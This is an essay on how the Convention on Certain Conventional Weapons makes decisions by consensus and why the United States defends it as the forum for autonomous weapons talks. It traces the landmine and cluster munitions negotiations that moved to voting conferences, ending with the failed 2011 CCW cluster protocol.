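# United States defence of the consensus-bound CCW as the forum for autonomous weapons talks

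## How the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decides

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. An example would be a drone that searches an area and strikes whatever its software classifies as an enemy vehicle. Governments have argued for more than a decade about whether such weapons need new international law. The United States has long held that this debate belongs in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so one objecting state can block a decision.

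Hardly any government defends a weapon with no human involvement. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the CCW's expert group on these weapons, said in a 2025 briefing, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, that everybody seems to agree on the need for some human judgement and that no military wants an unpredictable weapon. States disagree about whether the existing law of armed conflict, which already obliges forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, is enough. Many want a binding treaty. The United States, Russia, China and India prefer national guidelines or existing law, according to Amnesty International, cited in KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags* during the 2025 talks in New York. Interests matter as well as legal opinions. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the states most reluctant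 to accept a binding agreement are those that have the technology.

### A framework and five protocols

A United Nations conference of 85 states adopted the CCW in Geneva on 10 October 1980, and it entered into force in December 1983. The parent treaty contains general provisions on scope, joining and amendment, while the restrictions on weapons are all in protocols annexed to it. The International Committee of the Red Cross published the full text with its protocols as *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005).

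| Protocol | Adopted | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1980 | Weapons that injure mainly by fragments X-rays cannot detect |
| II | 1980, amended May 1996 | Landmines, booby-traps and similar devices |
| III | 1980 | Incendiary weapons |
| IV | 1995 | Blinding laser weapons |
| V | November 2003 | Explosive remnants of war, meaning unexploded and abandoned munitions |

Any party may propose a new protocol at any time. Under Article 8, the proposal goes to the UN Secretary-General, who asks the other parties whether they want a conference on it. If a majority agrees, and that majority includes at least eighteen states, the Secretary-General must convene one and invite all states, including those that are not parties. The parties can also take up a proposal at a Review Conference, the main CCW meeting, which they normally hold every five years. Either way, the conference must adopt the protocol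 "in the same manner as this Convention".

Adopting a protocol does not by itself bind any state. A state joining the CCW must accept at least two protocols of its choice and can accept others later. A new protocol enters into force six months after the twentieth state has notified its consent, and then only for the states that have consented. France joined the CCW in 1988 but accepted the incendiary weapons protocol only in 2002. The United States joined in 1995 and accepted that protocol in 2009. In a war where one side has accepted a protocol and another has not, the protocol still governs relations among the states that accepted it. It governs their conduct towards the other side only if that side accepts and applies the rules and notifies the Secretary-General.

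The parties to the CCW adopted its most recent protocol, Protocol V, in 2003, after two years of work by government experts. It is binding law for the states that have accepted it. In 2001 the parties had also extended the CCW from wars between states to civil wars. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which covered the November 2026 Review Conference, relayed the Guardian's statement that the CCW had passed no new laws regulating weapons in the past 30 years. Taken literally, that statement is wrong because of these two changes, but a narrower version is correct. Apart from the extension to civil wars, the CCW's last new restrictions on using a weapon date from the landmine amendments of May 1996, thirty and a half years before the conference. Protocol V outlaws no weapon and mostly concerns what parties to a conflict must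 do about munitions left behind (clear them, record them, warn civilians).

### Who belongs

The CCW has 128 High Contracting Parties, the treaty's term for the states that have joined. The United States signed on 8 April 1982 and ratified on 24 March 1995, according to the UN treaty register's entry for the *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*. It came late among the large military powers. China and the Soviet Union ratified in 1982, India in 1984, Pakistan in 1985 and France in 1988. Britain ratified a month before the United States, and Israel joined two days before the United States did.

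In his briefing, in den Bosch said the membership includes all major military powers, and called this an important distinction from some other weapons treaties. His description is accurate for the largest armed forces. However, the register does not list Iran or North Korea as parties, and Egypt, Nigeria, Sudan and Viet Nam have signed but never ratified. These states can attend and speak as observers, but the convention does not bind them.

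### What consensus means

Consensus in the CCW means that no delegation formally objects, and there is no vote. The chair presents a text, asks whether any delegation objects and, if none does, declares it adopted. A United Nations (2011) summary record shows the usual formula at a meeting on Protocol V. The chair said he would treat the draft as adopted unless a delegation objected, and the next line reads "It was so decided."

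A unanimous vote is more demanding than consensus because every state must vote yes. Under consensus, a government that dislikes a text or is undecided can let it pass by staying silent. In principle, a text could pass with ten supporters and 118 indifferent states, but a single objection would block it even if the other 127 states supported it.

The parties also apply the method in writing. In autumn 2025 the regional groups struggled to find anyone to chair the annual meeting. The parties eventually endorsed Arthur Kafeero, a Ugandan diplomat, through what the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) calls a written silence procedure, in which a circulated proposal stands if no party objects by a deadline. Kafeero's nomination was conditional on the parties cutting the meeting to one day and dropping the general debate, and they approved that condition through the same procedure.

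Counting formal objections would badly understate the effect of the consensus rule. Chairs want a text they can adopt, so they remove whatever a delegation has warned it will oppose before they ask for a decision. That delegation may then have no reason to object formally.

### Where the rule comes from

The word "consensus" does not appear in the eleven articles of the parent convention, and the rules of procedure do not set out a consensus rule either. In the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), the chapter on decision-making is a single sentence, under which the conference takes its decisions in accordance with Article 8. Article 8 requires the parties to adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention itself. The consensus rule therefore depends on how the conference of 1979 and 1980 adopted the convention.

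That conference had no voting rule. Its preparatory meeting worked under the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure* (1978), which allowed votes on some procedural questions. For instance, a majority could overrule the president, and two thirds could reopen a settled question. But it left the eleven rules reserved for decision-making blank, marked only "Pending". The United Nations' *Provisional Rules of Procedure* (1979), written for the conference itself, omits the blank chapter and all voting, evidently on purpose. Motions that earlier went "to the vote" now go "to the Conference for decision", and a rule on the president's "voting rights" has become a rule on his "participation in decision-making".

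The conference adopted those rules at its first meeting. According to the United Nations' *Final Report of the Conference to the General Assembly* (1980), the conference adopted the convention and three protocols on its last day, and the report's account of the proceedings mentions no vote on them. Eight states, including France, Italy, Japan and West Germany, had proposed a consultative committee of experts, which Italy described as a body to verify alleged violations. The conference "took note" of the idea but left it out of the treaty. Italy expressed great regret but acknowledged that the conference had probably achieved as much as was feasible at the time.

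The consensus rule therefore rests on practice, and Article 8 gives that practice some legal protection by referring back to it. States could write the requirement down when they wanted to. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, notes that the General Assembly's first special session on disarmament explicitly required the body that became the Conference on Disarmament to work by consensus. That session took place in 1978, the same year the CCW's drafters left their own chapter blank.

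The 2006 draft rules do not expressly forbid a vote or specify the majority it would need. A majority that tried to amend the rules would need "a decision of the Conference", which by standing practice one state can block. Meetings usually reuse existing rules, which further entrenches the practice. In 2008 a group of experts confirmed the rules that the Third Review Conference had used (United Nations, 2008), and the agenda for the 2026 preparatory committee again provided for confirming an existing set (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

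A president might be able to get round the consensus requirement by ruling that a text had passed. Under the United Nations draft rules of 2006, a president's ruling on a point of order stands unless the conference overrules it. Read literally, this means objectors would need consensus to overturn the ruling. This would be an aggressive use of a rule meant for keeping debate in order, and the losing states would surely dispute the validity of the result.

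### Where one state can stop the work

Most CCW work on autonomous weapons takes place in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The Fifth Review Conference created the group in 2016 and gave it ten days of meetings for 2017 (United Nations, 2017). Despite the name, it is a meeting of government delegations, open to every CCW party. Other states, the Red Cross, academics and campaign groups can take part as observers. The GGE discusses, drafts and reports to the parties, who decide what to do with the result, but it cannot adopt a treaty itself.

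The group's 2023 mandate, which in den Bosch read out in his briefing, was to draft and agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That wording left open whether the elements would end up in a treaty or a political declaration. The convention itself does not use the word consensus, but the parties wrote it into the mandate and also required the group to adopt its report by consensus. The mandate ran for three years, the group's first of that length, with two five-day sessions a year. In den Bosch used it to produce a "rolling text", a draft of possible elements that he revised after each session.

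The CCW decides by consensus, so one state can stop the talks on autonomous weapons when a meeting opens, when the parties set a mandate, or when they adopt a final text.

A meeting cannot start formal business without an agenda and rules of procedure. The provisional agenda for the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026 placed the adoption of these two documents third and fourth, well before any discussion of weapons. Russia has repeatedly taken advantage of this requirement. In 2022, it blocked procedural decisions at a GGE session for two days, until the Brazilian chair moved the discussion to an informal format. This allowed delegates to talk, but Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, complained that the change ended recording and live streaming and deprived the meeting of formal status. Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil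 Society* (2024) reports that at the annual meeting in November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules only with new limits on observers, so the parties met informally for all three days. Another dispute over observers disrupted the opening of the 2026 conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

The mandate is a less dramatic place to intervene and probably a more effective one. A group with instructions to discuss a subject cannot start negotiating a treaty on it, and changing the instructions takes another decision without objection. At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, the United States, Japan and other countries blocked any advance towards legally binding measures, The Japan Times (2021) reported. Five years later a clear majority wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The parties agreed instead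 to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, after Russia had refused the word "negotiate", according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. (Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, which advocates a treaty, but the Associated Press gave a similar account of the outcome in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).)

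Even a group with a broad mandate can finish without a substantive result, because its report needs consensus too. In July 2022, dozens of states brought detailed proposals to the GGE, nearly all of them combining prohibitions with regulations. Stop Killer Robots' *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions* records that the final report contained no prohibitions or regulations.

A state that allows negotiations to begin can still refuse the result. Because a negotiating mandate commits no state to anything, states more likely resist one for political reasons than for legal ones. Keeping the word "negotiate" out of a mandate is politically much easier than blocking a finished text, which a government would have to do alone and in public after others had spent years on the draft.

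### Two other routes

States that cannot get a decision in the CCW can go to the UN General Assembly, where all 193 UN members have a vote and none has a veto. Draft resolutions on weapons go first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then to the full Assembly. A resolution needs a simple majority of votes, or two thirds on important questions, not counting abstentions.

A General Assembly resolution of this kind does not bind states. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly makes recommendations to its members, and its binding powers mainly cover the UN's own affairs, such as the budget. Its resolutions can still carry some legal weight. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice accepted that they may provide evidence of an emerging rule of customary law, which is unwritten and grows out of what states do and accept as obligatory. The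 court also found that substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions had weakened the resolutions before it, so voting against a resolution that will pass anyway can reduce its legal weight.

The UN General Assembly can also start talks. In December 1977 it passed a resolution convening the conference that wrote the CCW, and another of its resolutions led to the 2025 consultations on autonomous weapons in New York.

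Willing states can also hold their own treaty conference outside the CCW and choose its rules. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an international conference adopts a text by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. The treaty then binds only the states that join it. Supporters of a ban on landmines did this in 1997, and supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did so in 2008. The rules UNODA publishes for meetings of the cluster munitions treaty's parties also allow two thirds of those present and voting to decide matters of substance.

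To compare how the forums decide, suppose that 128 states consider a text banning a type of autonomous weapon. One hundred favour it, 25 stay silent and three object. For simplicity, suppose also that the same states take part in each forum and that the silent ones abstain in any vote.

| Route | What happens to the text | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| CCW | It fails on three objections, where one would have been enough | Nobody |
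| General Assembly resolution | It passes by 100 votes to 3, with 25 abstentions | Nobody |
| Treaty conference that votes | It passes by 100 votes to 3, with 25 abstentions | The states that later join |

With 103 states voting yes or no, a two-thirds majority is 69 votes. The text has 100 votes in favour, so it would pass comfortably wherever a vote is held. It would pass even if the other 25 states all voted no, because 100 out of 128 is 78 per cent.

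Now suppose that the three objectors relent and stay silent. The CCW adopts the text as a protocol, and it binds only the hundred supporters that accept it, the same states that the treaty conference would have bound. No route can impose the ban on the three objectors without their consent, so they do not need to object in the CCW to avoid being bound. Their objection prevents the other states from making the rule inside the convention, where it would have the standing of a forum that includes the major military powers, but the hundred can still take the same text to a conference that votes.

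## 1996 to 2011: landmines and cluster munitions leave the consensus forums

Twice since the mid-1990s, states that could not get a weapons ban by consensus have moved the talks to a conference that could vote, banning anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States preferred a consensus forum both times. It joined the landmine conference for the last round and left without a deal, and it stayed away from the conference on cluster munitions. In 2011 it asked the CCW to adopt weaker rules on cluster munitions, but fifty states used the consensus rule to block the proposal.

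### The mines protocol of 1996

The CCW's First Review Conference closed on 3 May 1996 with an amended Protocol II on mines. The amended protocol bans the use of anti-personnel mines that ordinary detectors cannot find. Mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery, and hand-laid mines outside fenced and monitored ground, must destroy themselves after a set time. Whoever lays mines must clear them once hostilities end. Parties could delay complying with the detection and self-destruction rules for up to nine years.

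A state could therefore obey the protocol in full and go on laying mines indefinitely. More than 40 states already wanted a total ban. In *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, Maslen and Herby (1998), both members of the Red Cross delegation at the later treaty conference, describe widespread dismay at the result. The definition caused particular worry. It covered mines "primarily designed" to explode at the presence or contact of a person, and the Red Cross feared that a government would evade the rules by giving an obvious anti-personnel mine some other "primary" purpose.

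As the conference closed, the Canadian ambassador announced that his country would host a strategy meeting of states that wanted a ban, according to Maresca (2009). Fifty governments, including the United States, took full part in that meeting in Ottawa in October 1996. At the closing session, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked every government to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. The appeal surprised the delegates, and its success was far from certain. According to Maslen and Herby, many people then considered the amended protocol the strictest agreement that states would accept.

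Austria circulated a first draft within weeks. In December the General Assembly voted 157 to 0, with 10 abstentions, to urge states to pursue a binding agreement banning the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines.

### Washington tries the Conference on Disarmament

The United States sponsored that resolution, according to Velin (1997) in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, but wanted to negotiate the ban in the Conference on Disarmament. This separate body in Geneva then had 61 members and, like the CCW, works by consensus. American officials called for a worldwide treaty at its opening session on 20 January 1997, as Kozaryn (1997) reported for the Pentagon in *U.S. Seeks Global Land Mine Ban*.

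According to Arms Control Association (1997), the Clinton administration chose the Conference on Disarmament because its members included Russia and China, the leading mine producers, which opposed the Canadian effort, and because it saw a chance there to get an exception for the mines it used in Korea. American officials often pointed out that more than half of the 61 members had not committed to signing the Canadian-led treaty, and that those countries accounted for at least half of the world's "historical activity" with mines, according to Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*. However, Angola and Mozambique, two of the most heavily mined countries in the world, were not members.

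The conference never began negotiating a landmine ban. On 14 February 1997 its members adopted an agenda that did not mention one, and adding it would have required another consensus. Some of the resistance came from states that supported a ban, not only from mine producers. These states had a better option elsewhere and so had little reason to help a consensus forum succeed. Velin's sources close to Canada said that it wanted the conference to stay off the subject at least until the new treaty was ready, although Canada publicly supported taking it up there. Jacob Selebi, South Africa's ambassador to the conference, said his country would support nothing there that was inconsistent with a total ban.

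Meanwhile the Canadian-led talks, now called the Ottawa process, kept growing. In June 97 states signed a declaration in Brussels calling for a comprehensive ban and sending the Austrian draft to a final conference in Oslo. The White House began a policy review in July and announced on 18 August that the United States would take part in Oslo after all, in a statement reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Decision to Join Ottawa Process on Landmines* (1997). Officials said they would also keep trying to start step-by-step negotiations in the other forum, according to DVIDS, the Pentagon's news service.

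### Oslo, September 1997

The conference opened on 1 September with 90 states as full participants and 32 as observers. Norway had drafted the rules of procedure, and the participants adopted them by consensus, according to the ICRC's *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines* (1997). Where they could not agree, a two-thirds majority would decide. Only states that had formally supported the Brussels declaration could vote. Maslen and Herby note that Norway modelled these rules on those of the conference that wrote the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions. They regard voting as the traditional way to make humanitarian law and the CCW's consensus practice as a departure from it.

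The voting rule took away most of Washington's bargaining power. The United States could no longer block a text alone, and it needed 60 votes to change one if all 90 participants voted. The African delegations made that very hard because they united behind an immediate ban without exceptions. Velin describes them as a bloc large enough to deny the United States a two-thirds majority. Her list of participants includes 26 African states, five short of the 31 needed to block an amendment, but many other participants agreed with them.

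Washington's best-known request was to exempt activities in support of a United Nations command in places where such a command had concluded an armistice, which applied only to the Korean peninsula. President Bill Clinton gave the military reasons in *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters* (Clinton, 1997). There, 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a North Korean army of a million, 27 miles from Seoul, and he said mines would slow an attack until reinforcements came. He added that the mines lay in marked strips along the demilitarised zone, where no civilians lived. Delegates discussed the proposal at great length and decided they could not accept it.

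The Americans then dropped the geographic exception and asked instead to defer certain obligations for nine years, which would have let them keep mines in Korea until about 2006 while they developed alternatives. Nine years was also the longest delay that the amended CCW protocol allowed. This request had more support. Japan wanted a grace period too, and Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, discussed with Clinton by telephone whether Washington might drop all its demands except a long deferral. Campaigners and the firmest supporters of a ban denounced the idea. The conference considered a transition period open to any state, but the Americans did not think the version on offer was enough for them to join early, and the delegates dropped it.

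A third dispute was over American systems that scatter anti-personnel mines alongside anti-tank mines to stop soldiers from clearing the anti-tank mines. The draft treaty allowed anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which go off when someone tampers with the mine. Such a device had to be part of the mine, linked or attached to it, or placed under it. The United States proposed adding "or near", which would have made its loose anti-personnel mines count as anti-handling devices and kept three of its systems legal. One negotiator told Velin that this would relabel the mines without changing what they were.

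Clinton complained that the treaty explicitly permitted other countries' anti-tank systems but banned the American ones, even though the American mines destroyed themselves. He said that in thousands of tests, all but one had done so on time, and that one was an hour late. This was a fair point about the long-term danger to civilians, but until it destroys itself, a loose mine near an anti-tank mine can kill anyone who walks past, whereas an anti-handling device is supposed to go off only when someone disturbs it. The other delegations were trying to ban these loose mines, and the American wording would have reopened the definition they had just tightened.

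The United States also wanted a right to withdraw from the treaty if the country came under attack. An early Austrian draft had allowed a state to withdraw on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests. Several governments opposed any right of withdrawal because a state would be most likely to use it during a war, when the ban mattered most. After long negotiations, the conference allowed withdrawal on six months' notice, but a state that is in an armed conflict when the six months run out remains bound until the conflict ends. This was nearly the opposite of what the United States had asked for. When Clinton explained his decision, he did not mention this request and named only the provisions on the transition period and anti-tank mines.

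The United States also lost some smaller arguments. It asked for an exception covering mines on a party's territory that the party did not own, which would have helped allies that stored American mines, but the conference rejected it. The United States and Britain also failed to keep the preamble from implying that anti-personnel mines are indiscriminate by nature. The United States did a little better on another passage of the preamble, where it, France and Germany wanted to mention the Conference on Disarmament. Mexico, Ireland and others did not, and the compromise included the Conference on Disarmament in a list of forums where states should promote the ban.

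Some states, including Australia, Germany and Spain, were willing to accept some of the American demands. The majority disliked exceptions and also had a practical reason to refuse them. Delegates told Velin that Russia and China would not sign any clear ban in the foreseeable future, so weakening the text for the United States would still not bring those two countries in. Axworthy said the supporters of the ban wanted American participation but "were not prepared to pay any price" for it.

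On 16 September the American delegation asked for a 24-hour delay to look for support. The next day its head, Eric Newsom, told the conference that he had not found it, and the delegates approved the draft, according to RFE/RL (1997). They formally adopted the treaty on 18 September. No vote took place in Oslo. Selebi, who chaired the conference, and his assistants judged which position had a majority, and Velin writes that the Americans withdrew rather than force a vote they knew they would lose. The two-thirds rule influenced the outcome without a vote, much as the threat of an objection does in the CCW.

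Clinton announced on 17 September that he would not sign. He ordered the Pentagon to find alternatives so that the United States could stop using anti-personnel mines everywhere except Korea by 2003, and to have alternatives for Korea ready by 2006. He also returned to the Conference on Disarmament, where he hoped to start with an export ban covering the major producers. He said none of them had been present in Oslo. China was absent, but Russia, India and Pakistan had attended as observers. He also argued that a ban could not solve the problem until the big producers stopped making, selling and using mines. In December 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa, according to Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2017). The Conference on Disarmament never negotiated a landmine treaty.

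Maslen and Herby suggested in 1998 that states reconsider the CCW's practice of adopting agreements by consensus, but they did not want states to abandon the convention. Its amended protocol was still the minimum standard for countries that kept using anti-personnel mines, and no other treaty specifically governed the use and transfer of anti-vehicle mines. Supporters of the mine ban treaty and Washington agreed that states outside the ban needed some rules. Washington later made the same argument central to its case on cluster munitions.

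### From a failed mandate to Dublin

Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets or shells that open in the air and scatter smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many submunitions fail to explode and can kill civilians years later. The CCW's Protocol V dealt only with these unexploded remnants. In July and August 2006, Israel fired about four million submunitions into southern Lebanon, and as many as a million failed to explode, according to UN figures in The Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions*.

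The CCW's Third Review Conference met that November. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked the parties to agree rules that would reduce and eventually end the harm from cluster munitions, and around 30 countries supported negotiations. The parties could not agree on a mandate. They decided instead to hold a meeting of experts on how existing law applied to these weapons, as the United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2012) records. On the last day, 17 November, Norway announced that it would start talks outside the CCW.

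According to *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, a briefing by the British campaign group Article 36, the United States reversed its position in 2007 and called for a mandate to negotiate in the CCW, in reaction to the Norwegian talks. In November 2007 the parties agreed to "negotiate a proposal" while balancing military and humanitarian considerations. An article in the journal Disarmament Diplomacy described the mandate as weak and the CCW as unlikely to have achieved even that without outside pressure. The timing supports this view, since the parties had failed to agree on negotiations in November 2006 and accepted them a year later, when a rival treaty was well under way.

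The Norwegian talks, known as the Oslo process, restricted participation in a similar way to the 1997 talks. In February 2007, 46 states signed a declaration committing them to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. They included France, Germany and Britain, all of which had used or produced cluster munitions, according to an account from the Acronym Institute. By December 2007, 138 states were attending. But only states that had subscribed to a second declaration, made in Wellington in February 2008, could take part in the final conference in Dublin, so states had to accept the aim of a prohibition before they could negotiate there.

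The Dublin conference ran from 19 to 30 May 2008. During the second week Britain's prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced that his country would take all its cluster bombs out of service, and the participants soon agreed on a text. All 107 participating states adopted the treaty by acclamation. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States were absent, according to The Daily Star's *Cluster Bombs Ban text agreed after British move*. In December, 94 states signed the treaty, and it entered into force in August 2010.

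Campaigners have often pointed to the speed of both processes. In *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting*, Wareham told the CCW in 2023 that like-minded countries had negotiated strong treaties outside it in 15 months or less. The landmine treaty fits that claim, as it was adopted less than a year after Axworthy's appeal. The cluster munitions treaty took 15 months and a week from the first declaration, or 18 months from Norway's announcement.

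### What Washington said about the Oslo process

American officials said that the Norwegian talks dealt with the wrong problem and left out the most important countries. In a February 2008 white paper, the State Department argued that cluster munitions were a small part of the danger from unexploded weapons and supported a new CCW protocol, according to Foreign Policy Blogs (2008). Stephen Mathias, who led the American delegation to the CCW talks, called cluster munitions legitimate and in some cases essential. Congressional Research Service (2008) gives one military argument for them, which is that they allow a smaller force to take on a larger one.

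Stephen Mull, a senior State Department official, gave the fullest explanation on 21 May 2008, while the conference was meeting in Dublin. According to Common Dreams (2008), he called the effort flawed because the major producers and users were not taking part, and said the United States would not give up the weapons unilaterally. He was also predicting what other states would do, and the United States was helping to make that prediction come true by staying away. But Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel were absent too, and nothing suggests that American attendance would have brought them all to Dublin.

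Mull also warned about joint operations. The draft treaty prohibited its parties from assisting, encouraging or inducing anyone to do what it banned. NATO allies worried that this clause could apply if their soldiers planned a mission with American forces, or called for American air support, and the Americans used cluster munitions. Mull went much further and said, according to JURIST's *Cluster bomb ban would impede humanitarian efforts* (2008), that the draft would bar signatories from any military cooperation with states that refused to sign, including humanitarian and peacekeeping operations.

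That claim is weak. Human Rights Watch (2008) replied that the landmine treaty contained virtually the same wording, that 156 states had joined it, and that its members had kept operating with American forces without incurring liability. States could also settle doubtful cases by declaration, as Canada had done when it ratified the landmine treaty. Canada declared that merely taking part in a UN operation alongside a state that used mines did not amount to assistance. In a legal memorandum, Human Rights Watch (2008) and Harvard Law School argued that such declarations, along with practical arrangements between allies, could deal with most of the problem.

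The allies wanted firmer protection, and Washington pressed them to get it, which led to Article 21 of the treaty. The article allows a party to take part in military operations with states outside the treaty, even if those states might use cluster munitions. The party may not use them itself, and it may not expressly request their use when it alone controls the choice of munitions. It must also try to discourage other states from using them. The United States got much of what it wanted on joint operations without attending the conference, although it had got almost nothing by taking part in the 1997 one. It is hard to know how much American pressure contributed, because Britain and other allies needed such a clause for their own forces.

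### The American-backed protocol

The CCW talks continued during and after the Norwegian ones. In November 2008, Mathias (2008) defended an early draft in *Statement by U.S. Delegation to Group of Governmental Experts*, arguing that it would force parties to make major changes to their arsenals. The session ended the next day without agreement. Speaking for the campaign against cluster munitions, Goose (2008) said in *Statement to the Final Plenary of the Convention on Conventional Weapons* that the failure had surprised nobody in the coalition. In leaked guidance, the U.S. Department of State (2008) blamed a group of states that wanted provisions like those in the Dublin treaty. The department contrasted that treaty with the CCW, which it described as a framework that included all the major military powers and stockpilers.

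The talks progressed in 2010, when a new chair, Jesus Domingo of the Philippines, proposed banning cluster munitions made before 1980. By the Fourth Review Conference in November 2011, the draft would have had the following effects, compared with the treaty already in force.

| Type of cluster munition | Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Draft CCW protocol (November 2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Made before 1980 | Banned | Banned |
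| Made since 1980, without a safeguard | Banned | No transfers; a party could go on using them for up to 12 years |
| Made since 1980, with a safeguard | Banned, apart from a few types defined by weight, number of submunitions and similar features | Allowed, with limits on use and transfer |

A safeguard was a feature that reduced the number of live duds, such as a self-destruct mechanism. A munition also qualified if no more than 1 per cent of its submunitions were left unexploded across its intended conditions of use. The draft would also have required the parties to clear remnants, help victims and report on stocks, and they would have reviewed its technical annexes over time.

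The United States' main argument for the draft was its coverage. In *Now is the Time to Conclude a Legally Binding CCW Protocol* (2011), Phillip Spector, who led the delegation, told the opening session that the states unable to join the Dublin treaty held 85 to 90 per cent of the world's cluster munitions, and that a CCW protocol offered the only chance of putting those states under binding rules. The ban on pre-1980 weapons would immediately cover more than two million of the roughly six million American cluster munitions, containing over 100 million submunitions. By his count, that was more than the Dublin treaty had prohibited for all its members combined.

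Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, made the same case to reporters two days later, in the U.S. Department of State's *CCW Protocol on Cluster Munitions Would Have Immediate and Tangible Humanitarian Effect* (2011). He said the two agreements would complement each other. Countries that supported the Dublin treaty could still meet all its obligations and encourage others to join. The big military powers, which he thought would never join, would accept at least some rules where they had none.

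The 85 to 90 per cent figure was the share of world stockpiles held by states outside the Dublin treaty, so it was the most the protocol could have reached, not the share it would have banned. The immediate ban would have covered about a third of the American stockpile. The protocol would also have bound only the states that accepted it, and when a reporter asked Koh whether any had pledged to join, he did not name one. He said that adoption was the first step and admitted that getting 67 votes in the US Senate would be a challenge. Still, the Arms Control Association's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails* reports that China, India, Israel, Russia and South Korea all gave the draft at least tacit support. They had never done as much for the Dublin treaty.

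Opponents doubted that the ban on old weapons would protect many people. A diplomat from a state party to the Dublin treaty said the humanitarian argument worked only if armies meant to use munitions that old. Steffen Kongstad, who led the Norwegian delegation, cited findings that 90 per cent of the victims were civilians, regardless of when the munitions were made. The United States had also already decided to do most of what it was offering. Under a 2008 Pentagon policy, it would stop using munitions with a failure rate above 1 per cent after 2018. The protocol's 12-year deferral was looser, since a state that ratified it in 2012 could have used such weapons until 2024.

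William Lietzau, a Pentagon official who briefed alongside Koh, answered that replacing munitions took money and planning, and that states asked for a delay only when they seriously meant to comply. He also pointed out that the Dublin treaty did not ban every weapon with submunitions, and argued that a 1 per cent limit was a better measure of the danger to civilians than rules based on weight and number. This was a reasonable criticism of the definition, but it did not address opponents' fear that a second treaty with lower standards would make it respectable to use weapons that the first had stigmatised. A reporter raised the legal form of this objection with Koh, saying that states would for the first time be adopting a humanitarian law treaty that protected civilians less than one already in force.

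Koh replied that many areas of law contain several treaties with different obligations. Eric Danon, the ambassador of France, which belonged to the Dublin treaty, gave a better answer at the conference. He said that a limit on gas emissions does not make it legitimate to pollute up to the limit, and that anyone who thought a CCW protocol could undermine the Dublin treaty must have little faith in that treaty. The disagreement depended on whether stigma could restrain states outside the Dublin treaty. If it could, the protocol risked weakening that stigma; otherwise, rejecting the protocol meant giving up real limits for nothing.

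Several members of the Dublin treaty, including Australia and Germany, were willing to take the American view of this. Others opposed this protocol but were open to a different one. Ireland's government told its parliament, the Oireachtas (2012), that it had been prepared to negotiate an instrument compatible with the Dublin treaty. In July 2011, Austria, Mexico and Norway had offered an alternative draft that they hoped both camps could accept, with more general language and no definition of cluster munitions. Two Republican senators, Jon Kyl and Richard Lugar, urged the administration to resist that draft.

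### The last afternoon

The decision came on Friday 25 November 2011, in a session that opened at half past four, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011). When the conference reached the draft protocol, Spector proposed a long list of amendments. Many states had complained that the text could seem to authorise the use of cluster munitions, so he offered to remove most of its references to use. For states that could not join the Dublin treaty, the protocol would then regulate everything except use.

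The change met one of the complaints, and Danon called it a genuine concession. But it removed limits on use that had been one of the arguments for the draft. Costa Rica asked for a pause, and the delegates took a fifty-minute break.

When they returned, Costa Rica's representative spoke for his own country and 49 others, including Austria, Mexico, Norway, South Africa, Spain, Denmark, Lebanon and Afghanistan. He regretted that the amendments had arrived only hours before the end. He said the new text would allow states to keep producing weapons known to cause unacceptable harm and would not regulate their use in any form. He concluded that there was no consensus.

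The president then asked whether any party opposed adopting the protocol with the American amendments. The delegate of Honduras was surprised at the question, since his country had just joined forty-nine others in opposing the protocol. Norway, Uruguay, Austria and Ecuador repeated their objection. Nigeria's representative remarked that less enlightened company might hear the question as an invitation for anyone willing to oppose the United States to stand up. The president proposed deleting the decision on the protocol from the final document, and the conference agreed without objection.

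Supporters of the draft complained about its opponents' tactics. Poland's delegate spoke of obstruction by 50 states that were "not in fact a majority". Israel's delegate said that some of the 50 were not parties to the CCW and that others had never attended a meeting of the expert group. She was right that some were not parties, since Nigeria, for one, attended the conference as an observer. The Arms Control Association's figure of more than 50 opponents among the CCW's 114 parties is therefore doubtful. But Norway or Mexico alone could have blocked the protocol under the consensus rule, so neither complaint mattered.

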